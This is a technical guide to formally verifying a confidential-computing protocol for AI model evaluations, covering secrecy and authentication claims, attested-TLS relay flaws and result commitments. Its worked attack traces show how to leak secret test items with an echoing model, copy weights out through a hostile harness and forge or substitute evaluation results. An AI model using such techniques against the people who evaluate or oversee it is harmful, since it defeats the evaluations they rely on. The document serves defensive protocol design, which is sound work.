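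The random values also protect the uploads. In the example, `aenc` is not randomised, but D's submission includes x_m and E's includes x_h and x_t, so the attacker cannot rebuild either ciphertext from a guess. Replacing the commitments with hashes and deleting the x values would let the attacker check guesses against both the hashes and the ciphertexts.

### Strong secrecy and the score

Blanchet (2004), in *Automatic proof of strong secrecy for security protocols*, defines a stricter standard. A value is strongly secret if an adversary sees no difference when the value changes. In ProVerif, `noninterf t` tests whether

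```
P(t0) ≈ P(t1)
```

for all values t0 and t1 that the attacker can construct. Here the attacker knows both candidates from the start and can use them while the protocol is running, whereas `weaksecret` gives it a candidate only at the end.

A value can be strongly secret even if everyone can guess it. For example, the answer to whether a test includes questions about nerve agents is either "yes" or "no". The attacker already knows both words, so the answer can never be weakly secret.

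Strong secrecy also rules out partial leaks. Suppose t is a pair of items (q1, q2) and the enclave publishes q1. The attacker still cannot derive the pair, so weak secrecy of t holds even though half the test is public. Strong secrecy fails because the attacker can tell when q1 changes. A drafter who prefers trace properties can get some of this protection by modelling t as a list and claiming weak secrecy for each item separately. A verifier cannot find partial leaks if the model treats t as one indivisible value.

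`noninterf` works only for values declared as private names at the top of the file. If each session creates its own t inside the process, the query is true whatever the protocol does, because ProVerif has nothing to replace. The manual recommends `choice` for values created inside a process. The user writes `choice[t0, t1]` wherever the two versions of the process differ, and ProVerif compares the two versions.

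None of these tests account for message length. Real encryption generally reveals how long a message is, but according to the manual, its models leave this out because it is hard to handle. In an evaluation, the size of D's upload roughly gives the number of parameters in the model, and the size of E's gives an idea of the number of test items. If either figure is secret, the parties need to pad their uploads to an agreed size, and the verifier will not detect missing padding.

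A more basic problem is that no useful evaluation meets plain strong secrecy, because the protocol publishes a score that depends on m and t. D has the weights and may also have the harness, as Anthropic did in the 2024 trial. With both, a dishonest D can compute `eval(m, h, t0)` and `eval(m, h, t1)` for two test sets and see which matches the published score. Even if D is honest, a dishonest evaluator can have the same model scored on both sets with the same harness and make the same comparison.

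`weaksecret t` fails for the same reason when D knows the harness, although the real danger is smaller than the verifier's result implies. In the symbolic model, different test sets always give different scores, so a match proves that a guess is correct. In practice, many test sets can produce the same score, such as 83 per cent, so a match reveals only a few bits.

If no attacker has both m and h or can get the model scored with h, the verifier can instead miss a real leak. Since `eval` has no equations, the verifier treats the score as an opaque value that could have come from any test. It can therefore prove strong secrecy for an easy test and an impossible one, even though anyone who sees the score could tell them apart.

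### Pairs with the same permitted output

The specification should allow the score and nothing else. It can do so by comparing only test sets that produce the same permitted output:

```
For all t0, t1 with eval(m, h, t0) = eval(m, h, t1):
    P(t0) ≈ P(t1)
```

The secrecy claim for the weights compares `m0` and `m1` under the condition `eval(m0, h, t) = eval(m1, h, t)`. Publishing `hash(t)` violates the secrecy claim for the test items `t`, because the attacker can hash `t0` and `t1` and compare the results with the published hash. Publishing the score does not violate the claim, because the score is the same in both cases.

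Electronic voting has the same difficulty, since every election publishes a result that depends on the secret votes. Delaune, Kremer and Ryan (2009), in *Verifying Privacy-type Properties of Electronic Voting Protocols*, study several kinds of voter privacy, and Delaune and Kremer, in *Formalising security properties in electronic voting protocols*, summarise the definitions. They point out that changing one voter's vote gives no usable definition, because the change shows in the result. They let two honest voters A and B swap votes instead:

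```
S[A votes a | B votes b]  ≈  S[A votes b | B votes a]
```

S is the rest of the election. The total is the same on both sides, so an attacker who can tell the two sides apart must have learned something about who cast which vote. The definition needs two honest voters because, with only one, the dishonest voters could subtract their own votes from the total and learn the remaining vote.

Cryptographic definitions use similar conditions. In *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), the adversary picks two lists containing the same votes and must work out which list produced the ballots. *Is your vote truly secret?* (2023) requires the ballot box to be balanced. In its example, the adversary casts one Labour and one Conservative ballot and adds a single secret ballot. The tally is two to one for Labour, so the adversary learns that the secret vote was for Labour, but this isn't a win under the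 definition because no secret Conservative ballot balances the secret Labour one.

In an election, swapping two votes never changes the total. An evaluation has no comparable swap that both preserves the output and involves information worth keeping secret. If two evaluators exchange test sets, their published scores are swapped too. Reordering the items within one set preserves the score, but E has little reason to keep the order secret. The specification therefore has to state the equal-output condition explicitly.

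This creates a technical problem, because in the example protocol no two test sets satisfy the condition. Without equations for `eval`, the terms `eval(m, h, t0)` and `eval(m, h, t1)` are equal only if t0 and t1 are. The claim then compares each test set only with itself and is true of any protocol. The model needs an equation that makes some scores equal. For example, a test set can have two parts, with c standing for everything that affects the score and b for the rest of the wording:

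```
eval(m, h, set(c, b)) = grade(m, h, c)
```

The user then replaces b with `choice[b0, b1]` and leaves c unchanged. The score is `grade(m, h, c)` on both sides. The commitments hide b, which a bare hash would reveal. `choice` is better than `noninterf` here because, according to the manual, `noninterf` often produces false attacks when an equation applies to the secret.

### When a dishonest developer chooses the model

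The equal-output condition contains m, which a dishonest D chooses. Suppose D suspects that question q is in the test. D can submit a model that answers q correctly and leaves every other answer blank. If the score is above zero, q is in the test. E will find the score odd, but only after D has received it.

This is not an attack under the equivalence claim, which only covers pairs of test sets on which D's model gets the same score. Suppose two test sets are identical except that one contains q and the other has an equally easy question in its place. An ordinary model gets the same score on both, so the claim requires that D cannot tell them apart. D's special model gets different scores, so the claim does not cover the pair. D's choice of model therefore determines which differences between test sets the claim protects.

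Definitions of ballot secrecy can restrict what dishonest voters contribute. *Improving Automated Symbolic Analysis for E-voting Protocols* (2017) gives a condition under which the tally does not reveal the swap. Every valid ballot must either come from an honest voter or contain the same vote before and after the swap. This excludes, for example, a dishonest ballot that copies A's. The restriction does not help in an evaluation, because D's special model is exactly the same on both sides of the comparison and is therefore allowed. A dishonest voter adds one vote to a total that the election computes by fixed rules, whereas D supplies part of the function that the enclave applies to E's secret.

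Requiring indistinguishability only for pairs of test sets on which every possible model scores the same would cover almost no pairs, because some model scores differently on almost any two different test sets. A more practical solution is to keep the score from D, as the procedure of Trask and colleagues allows. If the enclave encrypts the score to E, D's permitted output is empty, and E can claim strong secrecy against D without any condition. This lasts only until E publishes the score. If D must have the score immediately, E has to accept the weaker goal that D learns nothing about the test except the score of one model of D's choosing.

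A second limitation is that the condition restricts only what leaks beyond the permitted output, not the output itself. Delaune and Kremer mention that their definition still works for a unanimous election, where the result reveals every vote. Similarly, if an evaluation's "score" were a complete copy of the test items, two test sets would have equal outputs only if they were identical, so the equivalence claim would hold. The weak claim would fail in that case, so a specification needs both claims.

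### A harness that returns the weights

A dishonest evaluator can make the output a copy of the weights. Let `copy` be a harness that ignores the test items and returns the model it was given:

```
eval(m, copy, t) = m
```

With this equation in the model, Tamarin finds the following attack on `weight_secrecy`:

```
Corrupt(E)
SubmitW(D, E, s, m)
Ran(D, E, s, m, copy, t, m)
K(m)
```

The attacker signs `copy` with E's key, and the enclave runs it as agreed and releases m instead of a score. Nobody has compromised D or the platform, so the claim fails. Adding `Corrupt(E)` to the exceptions would hide this attack as well.

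Without the equation, the same trace would end with the opaque term `eval(m, copy, t)`, from which the attacker can derive nothing, and the weight claim would hold. The proof would be correct, but it would not cover hostile harness code, because no harness in the formal model behaves that way. A reader who sees "proved, even with a dishonest evaluator" could easily miss this limitation.

Ideally, the attacker would write the harness and the verifier would try every possibility, but the symbolic model makes this difficult because it has only one attacker. A hostile harness inside the enclave has the weights m but can communicate only through its result. If the attacker acts as the harness, it learns m immediately and every protocol fails. The drafter therefore has to add hostile behaviour one equation at a time. A second useful equation is `eval(m, wrap(k), t) = senc(m, k)`, in which the harness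 encrypts the weights under a key the attacker knows. It defeats an enclave that checks only whether the result equals m.

Real designs restrict the harness in several ways. The sandbox of Schnabl and colleagues protects the enclave's program and earlier measurements from tampering, and the audit code returns one aggregated result. That result could still contain the weights unless the enclave limits its form. For E's hidden code, the approved list that Trask and colleagues propose must also leave out functions that leak the developer's intellectual property. It is easy to check whether a function uses the network, but whether it leaks the weights depends on what the harness does with the function's output. For example, a function that copies an array can leak the weights if the harness returns the copy as its score.

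The simplest protection is a fixed list of allowed results, such as the whole numbers from 0 to 100. The enclave checks r against the list and sends nothing if r isn't on it. In the model, the allowed scores are public constants, so neither m nor `senc(m, k)` passes the check, and `weight_secrecy` holds again with both equations in place. The harness can still leak a few bits per run by choosing among the allowed scores.

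The enclave can also keep the weights away from the harness altogether. It runs the model itself and passes only the answers on:

```
answers = run(m, t)
r = score(h, answers, t)
```

A harness that returns everything it receives now returns only answers, not weights, provided that the enclave isolates the harness from the weights. Thijsman and colleagues observe that ordinary confidential virtual machines hide their contents from the host but treat everything inside as mutually trusted. Their own design puts each party's code in a separate compartment, and its manifest could give the harness a channel for answers but none for weights. A proof based on `run` and `score` assumes that this separation works.

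### A model that repeats the questions

E faces the corresponding risk from the model. Let `echo` be a model that repeats each prompt as its answer, and `transcript` a harness that returns all the answers so that E's staff can read them:

```
run(echo, t) = t
score(transcript, answers, t) = answers
```

In the example protocol the result goes to both parties in the clear. A dishonest D who submits `echo` therefore receives the test:

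```
Corrupt(D)
SubmitT(D, E, s, transcript, t)
Ran(D, E, s, echo, transcript, t, t)
K(t)
```

The weights leaked only when E was hostile, but the test items can leak even when everyone is honest, because ordinary models often restate a question before answering it. If D honestly submits such a model and the enclave publishes the transcript, anyone on the network can read the items. This trace violates `item_secrecy` even though it contains no corruption.

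A harness that returned only a number from the fixed list would prevent the leak, but some evaluations need people to read the answers, as AVERI's did. The example protocol can send the answers to E alone by using two outputs in step 4:

```
X → D, E:  result, sign(result, sk)     with a score from the list
X → E:     aenc(answers, pkE)
```

E includes the public key pkE in its signed submission u, so D cannot substitute its own key. Both equations can stay in the model, and `item_secrecy` holds again, because the answers reach only E.

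E now receives free-text answers, which the fixed list of scores cannot filter, so `weight_secrecy` depends on keeping the weights out of those answers. Separating `run` from `score` prevents the harness from copying the weights into the answers, but an evaluator could still ask a very large number of questions and train an imitation of the model on the answers. The verifier cannot find that attack because it treats `run(m, t)` as an opaque term, so D should also limit how many answers E may collect.

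## Stating who is at the other end of an attested channel

The secrecy claims depend on D encrypting its weights to a key that the agreed enclave holds. If D encrypts them to an attacker's key, the attacker can decrypt them. D and E therefore need claims about who holds pk, and the enclave needs claims about who sent each submission. These are authentication claims, which link an event at one party to an event at another.

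### Lowe's four levels

Lowe's *A Hierarchy of Authentication Specification* (1997) ranks authentication claims by how much the two parties must agree on. The upload in step 3 can illustrate all four levels, which differ in what D must have done if the enclave has just run an evaluation in D's name.

```
Whenever Ran(D, E, s, m, h, t, r) occurs, unless Corrupt(D):

aliveness                 SubmitW(D, E', s', m')  for some E', s', m'
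weak agreement            SubmitW(D, E', s, m')   for some E', m'
non-injective agreement   SubmitW(D, E, s, m)
injective agreement       SubmitW(D, E, s, m), and no other Ran
                          has the same D, E, s and m
```

D's signature in step 3 secures the first three levels, and removing parts of it shows what each level adds. Without the signature, even aliveness fails, because D may never have heard of the evaluation.

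If D signs its weights but not the session s, an attacker can reuse last year's submission and have an outdated model tested as D's current one. Aliveness holds because D once submitted something, but weak agreement fails because D submitted nothing in this session.

If D signs s but not E's name, a dishonest evaluator E2 can take E's place:

```
SubmitW(D, E, s, m)
Ran(D, E2, s, m, h, t, r)
```

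Weak agreement holds, since D took part in session s, but non-injective agreement fails because the two events name different evaluators.

Non-injective agreement still allows one upload to count twice, for example after an operator rolls back the enclave. Injective agreement rules out this and other replays.

There are two common ways to write injectivity. The templates in the Tamarin Prover manual forbid a second finish with the same values, so those values must include something fresh. *Automatic Verification of Correspondences* (2008) instead requires that if one event happens n times, the other happens at least n times. In the example, s contains a new pk for every enclave, so either version works.

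### When the enclave does not know who is asking

D also needs a claim about the enclave, and it needs it before it sends the weights. The example's five events start with the submissions, so this claim requires a sixth:

```
Ready(P, s)   recorded by the enclave on machine P, after it has
              generated pk and before it sends the report
```

As with `Ran`, only an enclave running the agreed program records this event. D's claim is then:

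```
If SubmitW(D, E, s, m) occurs, then Ready(P, s) occurred
on some machine P, unless BreakP occurs.
```

This is stronger than aliveness, because D and the enclave agree on the whole of s. But it isn't weak agreement, which would require the enclave to identify D as the other party. At step 2 the enclave has only received a nonce from the network, and it would answer a nonce from anyone. An attacker could present nD as its own without the enclave detecting it.

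*Extending the Authentication Hierarchy with One-Way Agreement* (Wilson, Asplund and Johansson, 2023) defines two properties for this situation. One-way non-injective agreement requires the parties to agree on the data but does not require the authenticated party to know the other's name. One-way injective agreement also requires each completed run by one party to match a different run by the other. Wilson and colleagues used Tamarin to check small protocols that separate the levels of the authentication hierarchy, and showed that a protocol can have either weak agreement or one-way non-injective agreement without the other.

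They also show that a drafter doesn't need to specify which event came first. If some run had `SubmitW` before the matching `Ready`, the attacker could drop every message after `SubmitW`. The resulting run would have no `Ready`, so the claim would fail even without an ordering requirement.

In the example, the report in step 2 needs one-way injective agreement on s, once for D and once for E. The submissions in step 3 can meet Lowe's original levels, because each signature identifies its sender and covers s, which identifies the enclave through pk. The original levels also suit the signed result, because by then the enclave has both parties' identities.

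### Three questions behind "authenticated enclave"

People who call an enclave authenticated may mean that the hardware is genuine, that it runs the agreed program, or that it is the machine and session they meant to connect to. A party can have good evidence for one of these claims and none for another.

| Question | What D checks | Answered in the example? |
|---|---|---|
| Is the hardware genuine? | The signature on the report, against the platform's public key | Yes, unless `BreakP` |
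| Is it running the agreed program? | The measurement c | Yes, unless `BreakP` |
| Is this the session D opened? | The nonce nD and the key pk in the report | Yes, unless `BreakP` |
| Is this the machine D meant? | Nothing | No |

The last answer is "no" because all machines in the example share one platform key, which is why D's claim is about "some machine P". Wilson and colleagues describe the corresponding danger for attestation in general, where a verifier believes it has checked device A but device B produced the evidence.

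### A valid report on the wrong connection

Suppose a designer leaves pk out of the report. The enclave signs only `(c, nD, nE)` and sends pk alongside. An attacker on the network can now steal the weights without breaking any hardware:

1. D sends nD, and the attacker forwards it to the genuine enclave.
2. The enclave returns pk and a genuine report, `sign((c, nD, nE), skP)`.
3. The attacker keeps the report, replaces pk with its own key pkA, and sends both to D.
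4. D checks the signature, the measurement and the nonce. All are correct, so D encrypts its weights to pkA.
5. The attacker decrypts them.

Writing sA for the session as D sees it, `(c, pkA, nD, nE)`, the trace is:

```
Ready(P, s)
SubmitW(D, E, sA, m)
K(m)
```

No enclave ever recorded `Ready(P, sA)`, so D's claim fails. The nonce didn't help, because the attacker simply obtained a new report for it.

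The attacker cannot hide the theft by re-encrypting D's submission to the real enclave, because D signed sA and the enclave accepts only submissions for its own s. D would see the evaluation fail, but the attacker would already have the weights. A service that doesn't identify its clients has no such check, so an attacker can forward each request and return the genuine answer without the client noticing.

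Putting pk into the report stops the attack. The attacker would need a report containing both c and pkA, and the agreed program reports only a key it generated itself.

### Attested TLS and the wrong server

Real systems often build the channel on TLS, the protocol that secures ordinary web connections. In TLS 1.3, the client and the server send each other public key shares, `g^x` and `g^y`, and each uses the other's share to compute the secret `g^xy`. They derive their encryption keys from this secret and the messages exchanged so far. The server also signs these messages with the private key for its certificate, so the client knows whose share it received.

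Attested TLS adds an attestation report to this exchange. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analysed two such protocols. Intel's RA-TLS creates the report before the connection starts. TLS-a, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), creates it during the handshake and includes a nonce from the client.

In both protocols, the server sends the report instead of an ordinary certificate. The report covers a public key that the server just generated, and the server signs the handshake with the matching private key. The client therefore learns which software is running but not whose server it is. An attacker can divert the connection to any other server that runs the same software in an enclave, and every check still passes. Sardar and colleagues point out that one compromised enclave anywhere in the world could then break the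 security of all these connections.

Sardar (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS Protocols*, sets out the goals and the ProVerif results:

| Goal | RA-TLS | TLS-a |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has altered the report | holds | holds |
| The report is fresh | fails | holds |
| The attestation key, the server's attested key and the client's traffic key are protected | holds | holds |
| The client has authenticated the server | fails | fails |
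| The report belongs to this connection | fails | fails |
| Both sides agree on all attestation and TLS values | fails | fails |

Most of these goals are one-way agreements with a compromise clause. The integrity of the report, for instance, may fail only if the attestation key leaks or the hash function is weak. For the goal that the report belongs to this connection, Sardar uses a different form, which he calls a correlation property:

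```
If the client records (report, k) and the server records (report, k'),
then k = k'.
```

He states the property for three values of k: the shared secret `g^xy`, the key that protects the handshake, and the key that protects the application data. It has no compromise clause. The example protocol has the same property with pk in place of k, since pk is part of the report.

Sardar had already told an IETF mailing list in February 2025 that TLS-a fails to authenticate the server even if attestation works perfectly. In the repairs he sets out message by message, the server signs the handshake with both a certified long-term key and the attested key. All five repairs he tested restore server authentication. Only one also ties the attestation report to the shared secret and the handshake key, by including a value derived from them. None ties the report to the key for the application data.

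Diversion is less harmful in the example protocol than in an ordinary cloud service. D and E already treat the operator as an adversary, so they lose little if their secrets reach an unbroken machine under a different operator. The agreed program will still accept only their two signed submissions. But an attacker who has broken one old machine, perhaps by physically tampering with it, can divert D to that machine and read the weights. This leak would not violate the weight secrecy claim, because `BreakP` has occurred, even though the machine D meant to use is intact.

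### Relays during the handshake

In a relay attack, the connection ends at the attacker, who shows the client a report from a genuine enclave. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) used ProVerif to test seven ways of binding a report to a TLS handshake, and all seven failed. These include using a client nonce, the server's public key, a value derived early in the handshake, and combinations of these. The combination of a client nonce and the server's public key appears in Contrast by Edgeless Systems, in Cocos AI, in a project of the Confidential Computing Consortium and in a specification by Meta.

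This combination resembles the example protocol, but it uses the public key differently. In the example, D encrypts its weights to pk, whereas in attested TLS the reported key only signs the handshake, and the two sides derive the encryption keys from fresh key shares. An attacker who has the private signing key can choose its own key share, sign it, and ask the genuine enclave for a report that covers the public key and the client's nonce. The client then accepts the connection, and the attacker can read everything sent over it.

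The likelihood of such a leak is debatable. The signing key is normally inside the enclave, and an attacker who can extract it could probably extract the data too. Sardar and colleagues reply that the key can become predictable without a break-in, for example through a faulty random number generator or a cloned virtual machine. Some AMD processors have returned insufficiently random values while signalling success. However, the key shares usually come from the same generator, so this fault could defeat even a perfect binding. The better argument seems to be that a server may reuse one signing key for many connections, so a single leak exposes all later connections, whereas a leaked key share exposes only one.

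According to the draft's disclosure history, Cocos AI published a security advisory on 23 March 2026 with a severity of 7.8 out of 10. The public vulnerability record, CVE-2026-33697, followed three days later with a severity of 7.5. Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* describes the findings and lists its own product among the vulnerable ones. The TLS-a team withdrew its draft in July. In September another vendor, Privasys, archived two of its vulnerable implementations and moved to attestation after the handshake.

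Sardar and colleagues want all developers to make that move, because a report produced after the handshake can cover the connection's final keys. They argue for one side in a working draft, although the ESORICS 2026 conference has accepted the underlying paper after peer review. Sardar's own analysis of a post-handshake protocol was still unfinished in November 2025.

### Other bindings

A newer IETF draft keeps attestation in the handshake but changes the value the report covers, and adds later attestation to renew the check. Sardar and colleagues object that the new value still contains no shared secret and so cannot prevent a relay. They also see no reason to keep the early report if the later one is sufficient.

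Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, agrees that the flaw needs fixing but says that it affects one way of binding a report to a connection and leaves the hardware's guarantees intact. He recommends attest-then-provision, which his employer, Anjuna, sells. In this pattern, secrets are sent only after attestation succeeds. That order alone does not prevent the five-step attack above, in which D also checked a report before sending anything. The secrets must also be encrypted under a key that the report covers.

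*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) binds the report to the server's current key share. Its system, TLSLatch, needs no changes to the application, the TLS library or the certificates. An agent inside the virtual machine monitors the handshake and requests a report over a hash of `g^y`. A second agent, on the client's side, lets the first handshake message through and holds back everything after it until the report passes verification. The client's agent then stops intervening, and the connection continues as ordinary TLS.

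The value `g^y` is public, so this binding contains no shared secret either, but Gu and colleagues argue that it doesn't need one. An attacker can copy `g^y` and its report into another handshake, and can even sign that handshake with a stolen certificate key, but without `y` it cannot compute `g^xy` or read the data. If the attacker uses its own share instead, the report won't match. So a report could appear in two handshakes with different shared secrets, which would violate Sardar's correlation property, and the attacker would still learn nothing. If the correlation property fails, a drafter should therefore check a secrecy claim to see whether the attacker can learn anything.

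The written proof assumes that the agent endorses only shares that the protected TLS software has itself generated and used, and that y never leaves the virtual machine. It covers new connections but not resumed ones. It also doesn't cover an attacker who controls an enclave that the client would accept, so it doesn't establish which machine the client has reached.

Gu and colleagues compare designs by the private key that an attacker would have to copy in order to receive data in the enclave's place, and by how long the report's link to that key lasts. The example protocol fits into the same scheme:

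| Design | Private key the attacker must copy | How long the link lasts |
|---|---|---|
| RA-TLS | The server's signing key | Until the operator renews it |
| Alibaba's confidential AI service | The node's key for setting up sessions | Until the operator renews it |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | The node's key for decrypting requests | Until the operator renews it |
| TLSLatch | y, the secret behind the current key share | One connection |
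| The example protocol | The enclave's private key sk | One evaluation |

TLSLatch is also practical. On real hardware, small requests took 57 to 66 per cent less time than with a design that runs one TLS connection inside another. But D and E should avoid its batch mode when sending weights or test items, because it confirms connections only at intervals and they may already have sent the secrets by the time a check fails.

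### What D and E should require before they send anything

The claims below use the same example, except that each machine has its own platform key. `BreakP(P)` records that the attacker has broken machine P and has the private keys of its enclaves. D and E agree on P in advance and check the report against P's key.

```
1.  If SubmitW(D, E, s, m) occurs, then Ready(P, s) occurred,
    unless BreakP(P) occurs.

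2.  If SubmitT(D, E, s, h, t) occurs, then Ready(P, s) occurred,
    unless BreakP(P) occurs.

3.  If Ran(D, E, s, m, h, t, r) occurs, then SubmitW(D, E, s, m)
    occurred, unless Corrupt(D) occurs.

4.  If Ran(D, E, s, m, h, t, r) occurs, then SubmitT(D, E, s, h, t)
    occurred, unless Corrupt(E) occurs.
```

D should require claims 1, 3 and 4, and E should require claims 2, 3 and 4.

Under claims 1 and 2, the key belongs to the agreed program, in this session, on machine P. A break of any other machine no longer excuses a failure of either claim. The secrecy claims for the weights, the harness and the test items should likewise use `BreakP(P)` in place of `BreakP`.

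AMD's SEV-SNP can support naming a specific machine because one of its signing keys is derived from secrets unique to each chip, as Sardar and colleagues note. Cloud customers often can't choose a particular machine. The parties can then agree on a list of machines, and a break of any machine on the list becomes an exception to the security goal. Naming the machine does not make its owner trustworthy, and in the 2026 pilot the machine belonged to the developer's own company.

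Claims 3 and 4 identify each submitter to the other, and both parties need both claims. D needs more than claim 4, which is that the evaluator named in the run really supplied the harness and the test items. If D's signature doesn't cover E's name and an honest evaluator E2 joins the session by mistake, claim 4 holds because E2 did submit them, but claim 3 fails because D never submitted anything for an evaluation with E2.

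Claim 4 has to make an exception for `Corrupt(E)` because the enclave identifies E only by its key, and anyone who has the key can submit as E. This is in tension with the rule that the other side's corruption must not excuse a failure of D's goals. The exception covers only the evaluator named in the run, so the corruption of E2 does not excuse a false submission in E's name. The secrecy claim for the weights has no such exception.

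When D uploads its weights, claims 3 and 4 are still about the future. They assure D that the enclave will not run the weights unless someone holding E's key has submitted a harness and test items for the same session. They don't show that E has joined yet. If D wants to know this before it uploads anything, the protocol needs another message between steps 2 and 3:

```
E → D:  sign(("present", D, E, s), skE)
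```

D checks the signature and the session before it sends the weights. Because the message contains the word "present", no one can pass it off as part of a submission. Since s contains nD, the message must be new. E can ask D for the same message in return, signed with skD.

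## Binding the result to the model, the harness and the test items

At the end of the protocol, E has a signed result and must decide whether to believe the score in it. E's claim of result integrity links its acceptance to the run that produced the score:

```
If AcceptE(D, E, s, com_m, h, t, r) occurs, then earlier
Ran(D, E, s, m, h, t, r) occurred for some m and x_m
with com_m = commit(m, x_m), unless BreakP(P) occurs.
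```

So if E accepts r, an enclave with the agreed measurement c ran E's harness and test items on some model that opens the commitment, and obtained r. c isn't listed separately in the formal claim because it is part of s and only an enclave running the agreed program records `Ran`. The claim holds even under `Corrupt(D)`, since a dishonest developer has the most to gain from a false score.

D's claim is the mirror image and has to hold when E is dishonest:

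```
If AcceptD(D, E, s, m, com_h, com_t, r) occurs, then earlier
Ran(D, E, s, m, h, t, r) occurred for some h, t, x_h and x_t
with com_h = commit(h, x_h) and com_t = commit(t, x_t),
unless BreakP(P) occurs.
```

This doesn't assure D that the test was fair. It only stops E from running one test and later claiming to have run another.

Both claims hold in the example. Each side has checked a report from machine P that contains pk, so a result signed with the matching private key comes from the agreed program, which signs only what it has just run. Each side also checks that the result contains its own commitments. The claims hold even if a thief has the accepting party's signing key. For example, a thief with skE could submit a different test in E's name, but E would reject the result because the commitments wouldn't match its own.

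### Why the claims use commitments

`AcceptE` contains com_m, a commitment to the weights m, instead of the weights themselves. In Tamarin, the rule for a step can only use values that the party has received or generated. To include m in `AcceptE`, a drafter would have to pass the weights to E through a fact that matches no message in the real protocol, and the proof would then be about an evaluator who has the weights. E can hold com_m without learning m. To ensure that the two match, the enclave must compute com_m itself from the weights it runs. If it copied a commitment that D supplied, D could submit one model with a commitment to another.

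There is a shorter version of E's claim that looks equivalent (leaving out the exception):

```
For all m and x_m: if AcceptE(D, E, s, commit(m, x_m), h, t, r)
occurs, then Ran(D, E, s, m, h, t, r) occurred earlier.
```

The shorter version of the claim only covers acceptances whose fourth argument has the form of a commitment. If someone later replaces the protocol's commitments with hashes and forgets to update the claim, no acceptance will match. The shorter version will then be true whatever the enclave ran, whereas the longer version would fail immediately.

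The claims also assume that nobody can open a commitment in two ways. This holds automatically in the symbolic model, where `commit` has no equations. A real commitment might be a hash of x_t followed by t. If x_t can have any length, E can later move the first question from t to the end of x_t without changing the hash, and then deny that the question was in the test. Fixing the length of x_t prevents this.

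### Leaving out one field at a time

The signed result in the example is `(c, s, r, com_m, com_h, com_t)`. Each field's purpose is easiest to see by considering what an attacker could do by changing that field if it were sent alongside the signed data but not signed itself.

Without com_m, a dishonest D can submit a well-behaved model m1 and replace the commitment with one to its actual product, m2:

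```
Corrupt(D)
SubmitT(D, E, s, h, t)
Ran(D, E, s, m1, h, t, r)
AcceptE(D, E, s, commit(m2, x), h, t, r)
```

D can later open the commitment and show that m2 received a score it never earned.

Without com_h, E is still fairly safe, because the enclave accepts only a harness that E signed for this session. It is D who loses protection. A dishonest E can run one harness and show D a commitment to another:

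```
Corrupt(E)
SubmitW(D, E, s, m)
Ran(D, E, s, m, h1, t, r)
AcceptD(D, E, s, m, commit(h2, x), com_t, r)
```

Even a small change to a harness can affect a model's score. Schnabl and colleagues tested a compressed Llama model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Its accuracy was 51.4 per cent over all responses and 57.4 per cent when they excluded responses the harness could not parse.

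Without com_t, E can write questions designed to make this particular model fail and present the score as the result of a standard test. D and E could also collude by running an easy test and publishing a commitment to a hard one. D's claim assumes that D is honest, and E's claim assumes that E is honest, so neither covers collusion. A regulator that relies on published results therefore needs its own acceptance event and a claim that allows both `Corrupt(D)` and `Corrupt(E)` to occur.

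Taking out s alone changes nothing in the example. The signature under pk already identifies the session, and so do E's fresh random values in com_h and com_t. The field becomes essential if a designer signs results with a long-lived platform key and replaces the commitments with plain hashes. An attacker can then answer today's evaluation of m2 with last month's result for m1:

```
Ran(D, E, s1, m1, h, t, r1)
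Ran(D, E, s2, m2, h, t, r2)
AcceptE(D, E, s2, hash(m1), h, t, r1)
```

E recognizes its own harness and test items in the result but cannot tell which model the other hash belongs to, unless it kept last month's result and compares the two.

### What Attestable Audits signs

The audit algorithm of Schnabl and colleagues makes both simplifications. The enclave requests two attestations from the hardware, one before the uploads and one after the run. M_q is the model, usually in compressed ("quantised") form, AC is the audit code, AD is the audit dataset and R is the result.

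| Lines | What the enclave does | What the attestation covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 | Generates a key pair and publishes the first attestation | The software image and the public key |
| 6–8 | Receives and decrypts M_q | |
| 10–12 | Receives and decrypts AC and AD | |
| 14–15 | Puts M_q and AC in a sandbox, runs them on AD and obtains R | |
| 16 | Hashes M_q, and hashes AC and AD together | |
| 17 | Requests the second attestation | The software image and the two hashes |
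| 19–21 | Publishes R, publishes the second attestation and shuts down | |

The second attestation doesn't cover the result R, although Schnabl and colleagues write that it binds the model and the audit to the result. Its name in the listing includes R, but line 17 doesn't pass R to the hardware. An attacker on the network can therefore replace a published result of 51 with 90, and the attestation will still verify.

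This is probably one of several slips in the listing. Line 11 derives the auditor's key from the developer's ciphertext, so the auditor's upload would not decrypt. In a separate algorithm that compresses the model beforehand, the enclave encrypts the compressed weights under a value visible to anyone on the network, although the text specifies the secret key. But someone who builds a system from the listing would reproduce these flaws. A reader could easily think line 17 satisfies the paper's goal G2, that outputs are bound to an approved audit. It is harder to think it satisfies the agreement claim, because r appears in both `Ran` and `AcceptE`, and a verifier would find the substitution immediately.

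The second attestation also omits the public key from the first. It shows that some enclave with this image held these inputs, but that may not be the enclave the auditor uploaded to.

The order of lines 14 to 16 is also risky. The enclave runs the uploaded code before hashing it, so code that could overwrite the enclave's copy of the model could control the hash in the attestation. Schnabl and colleagues rely on the sandbox to prevent this. Hashing first would be safer. *Kettle* (2026), a paper on proving how software was built, describes an earlier system that records a hash of the source code before the untrusted build starts.

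Finally, one hash covers both AC and AD, so the auditor cannot prove which code it used without also revealing the dataset. E in the example avoids this because it can open com_h while keeping com_t closed.

### Reports as terms

A drafter does not have to model attestation from scratch. Jacomme, Kremer and Scerri (2017), in *Symbolic Models for Isolated Execution Environments*, extended a process language that Tamarin can check with two constructs. A process written `(P)@l` runs at location l, which stands for the program in the enclave. When the process reports a message x, it gets the term `report(x, l)`, and anyone can check it:

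```
check(report(x, l), l) = x
```

The attacker can produce reports for every location except those the drafter has declared trusted. This matches the rule in the example that gives the cloud operator signed reports for any measurement except c. Step 4 then looks roughly like this:

```
( ...
  event Ran(D, E, s, m, h, t, r);
  let q = report((s, r, com_m, com_h, com_t)) in
  out(q)
)@c
```

With locations, the verifier never has to handle programs as data. But the tool does not check that each location belongs to only one program, so the drafter must ensure this. A location can also have parameters. For a key exchange, Jacomme and colleagues use the pair `(l, x)`, where `x` is a public key built into the program. A harness in the measured image would fit the same pattern, with the location `(c, h)`.

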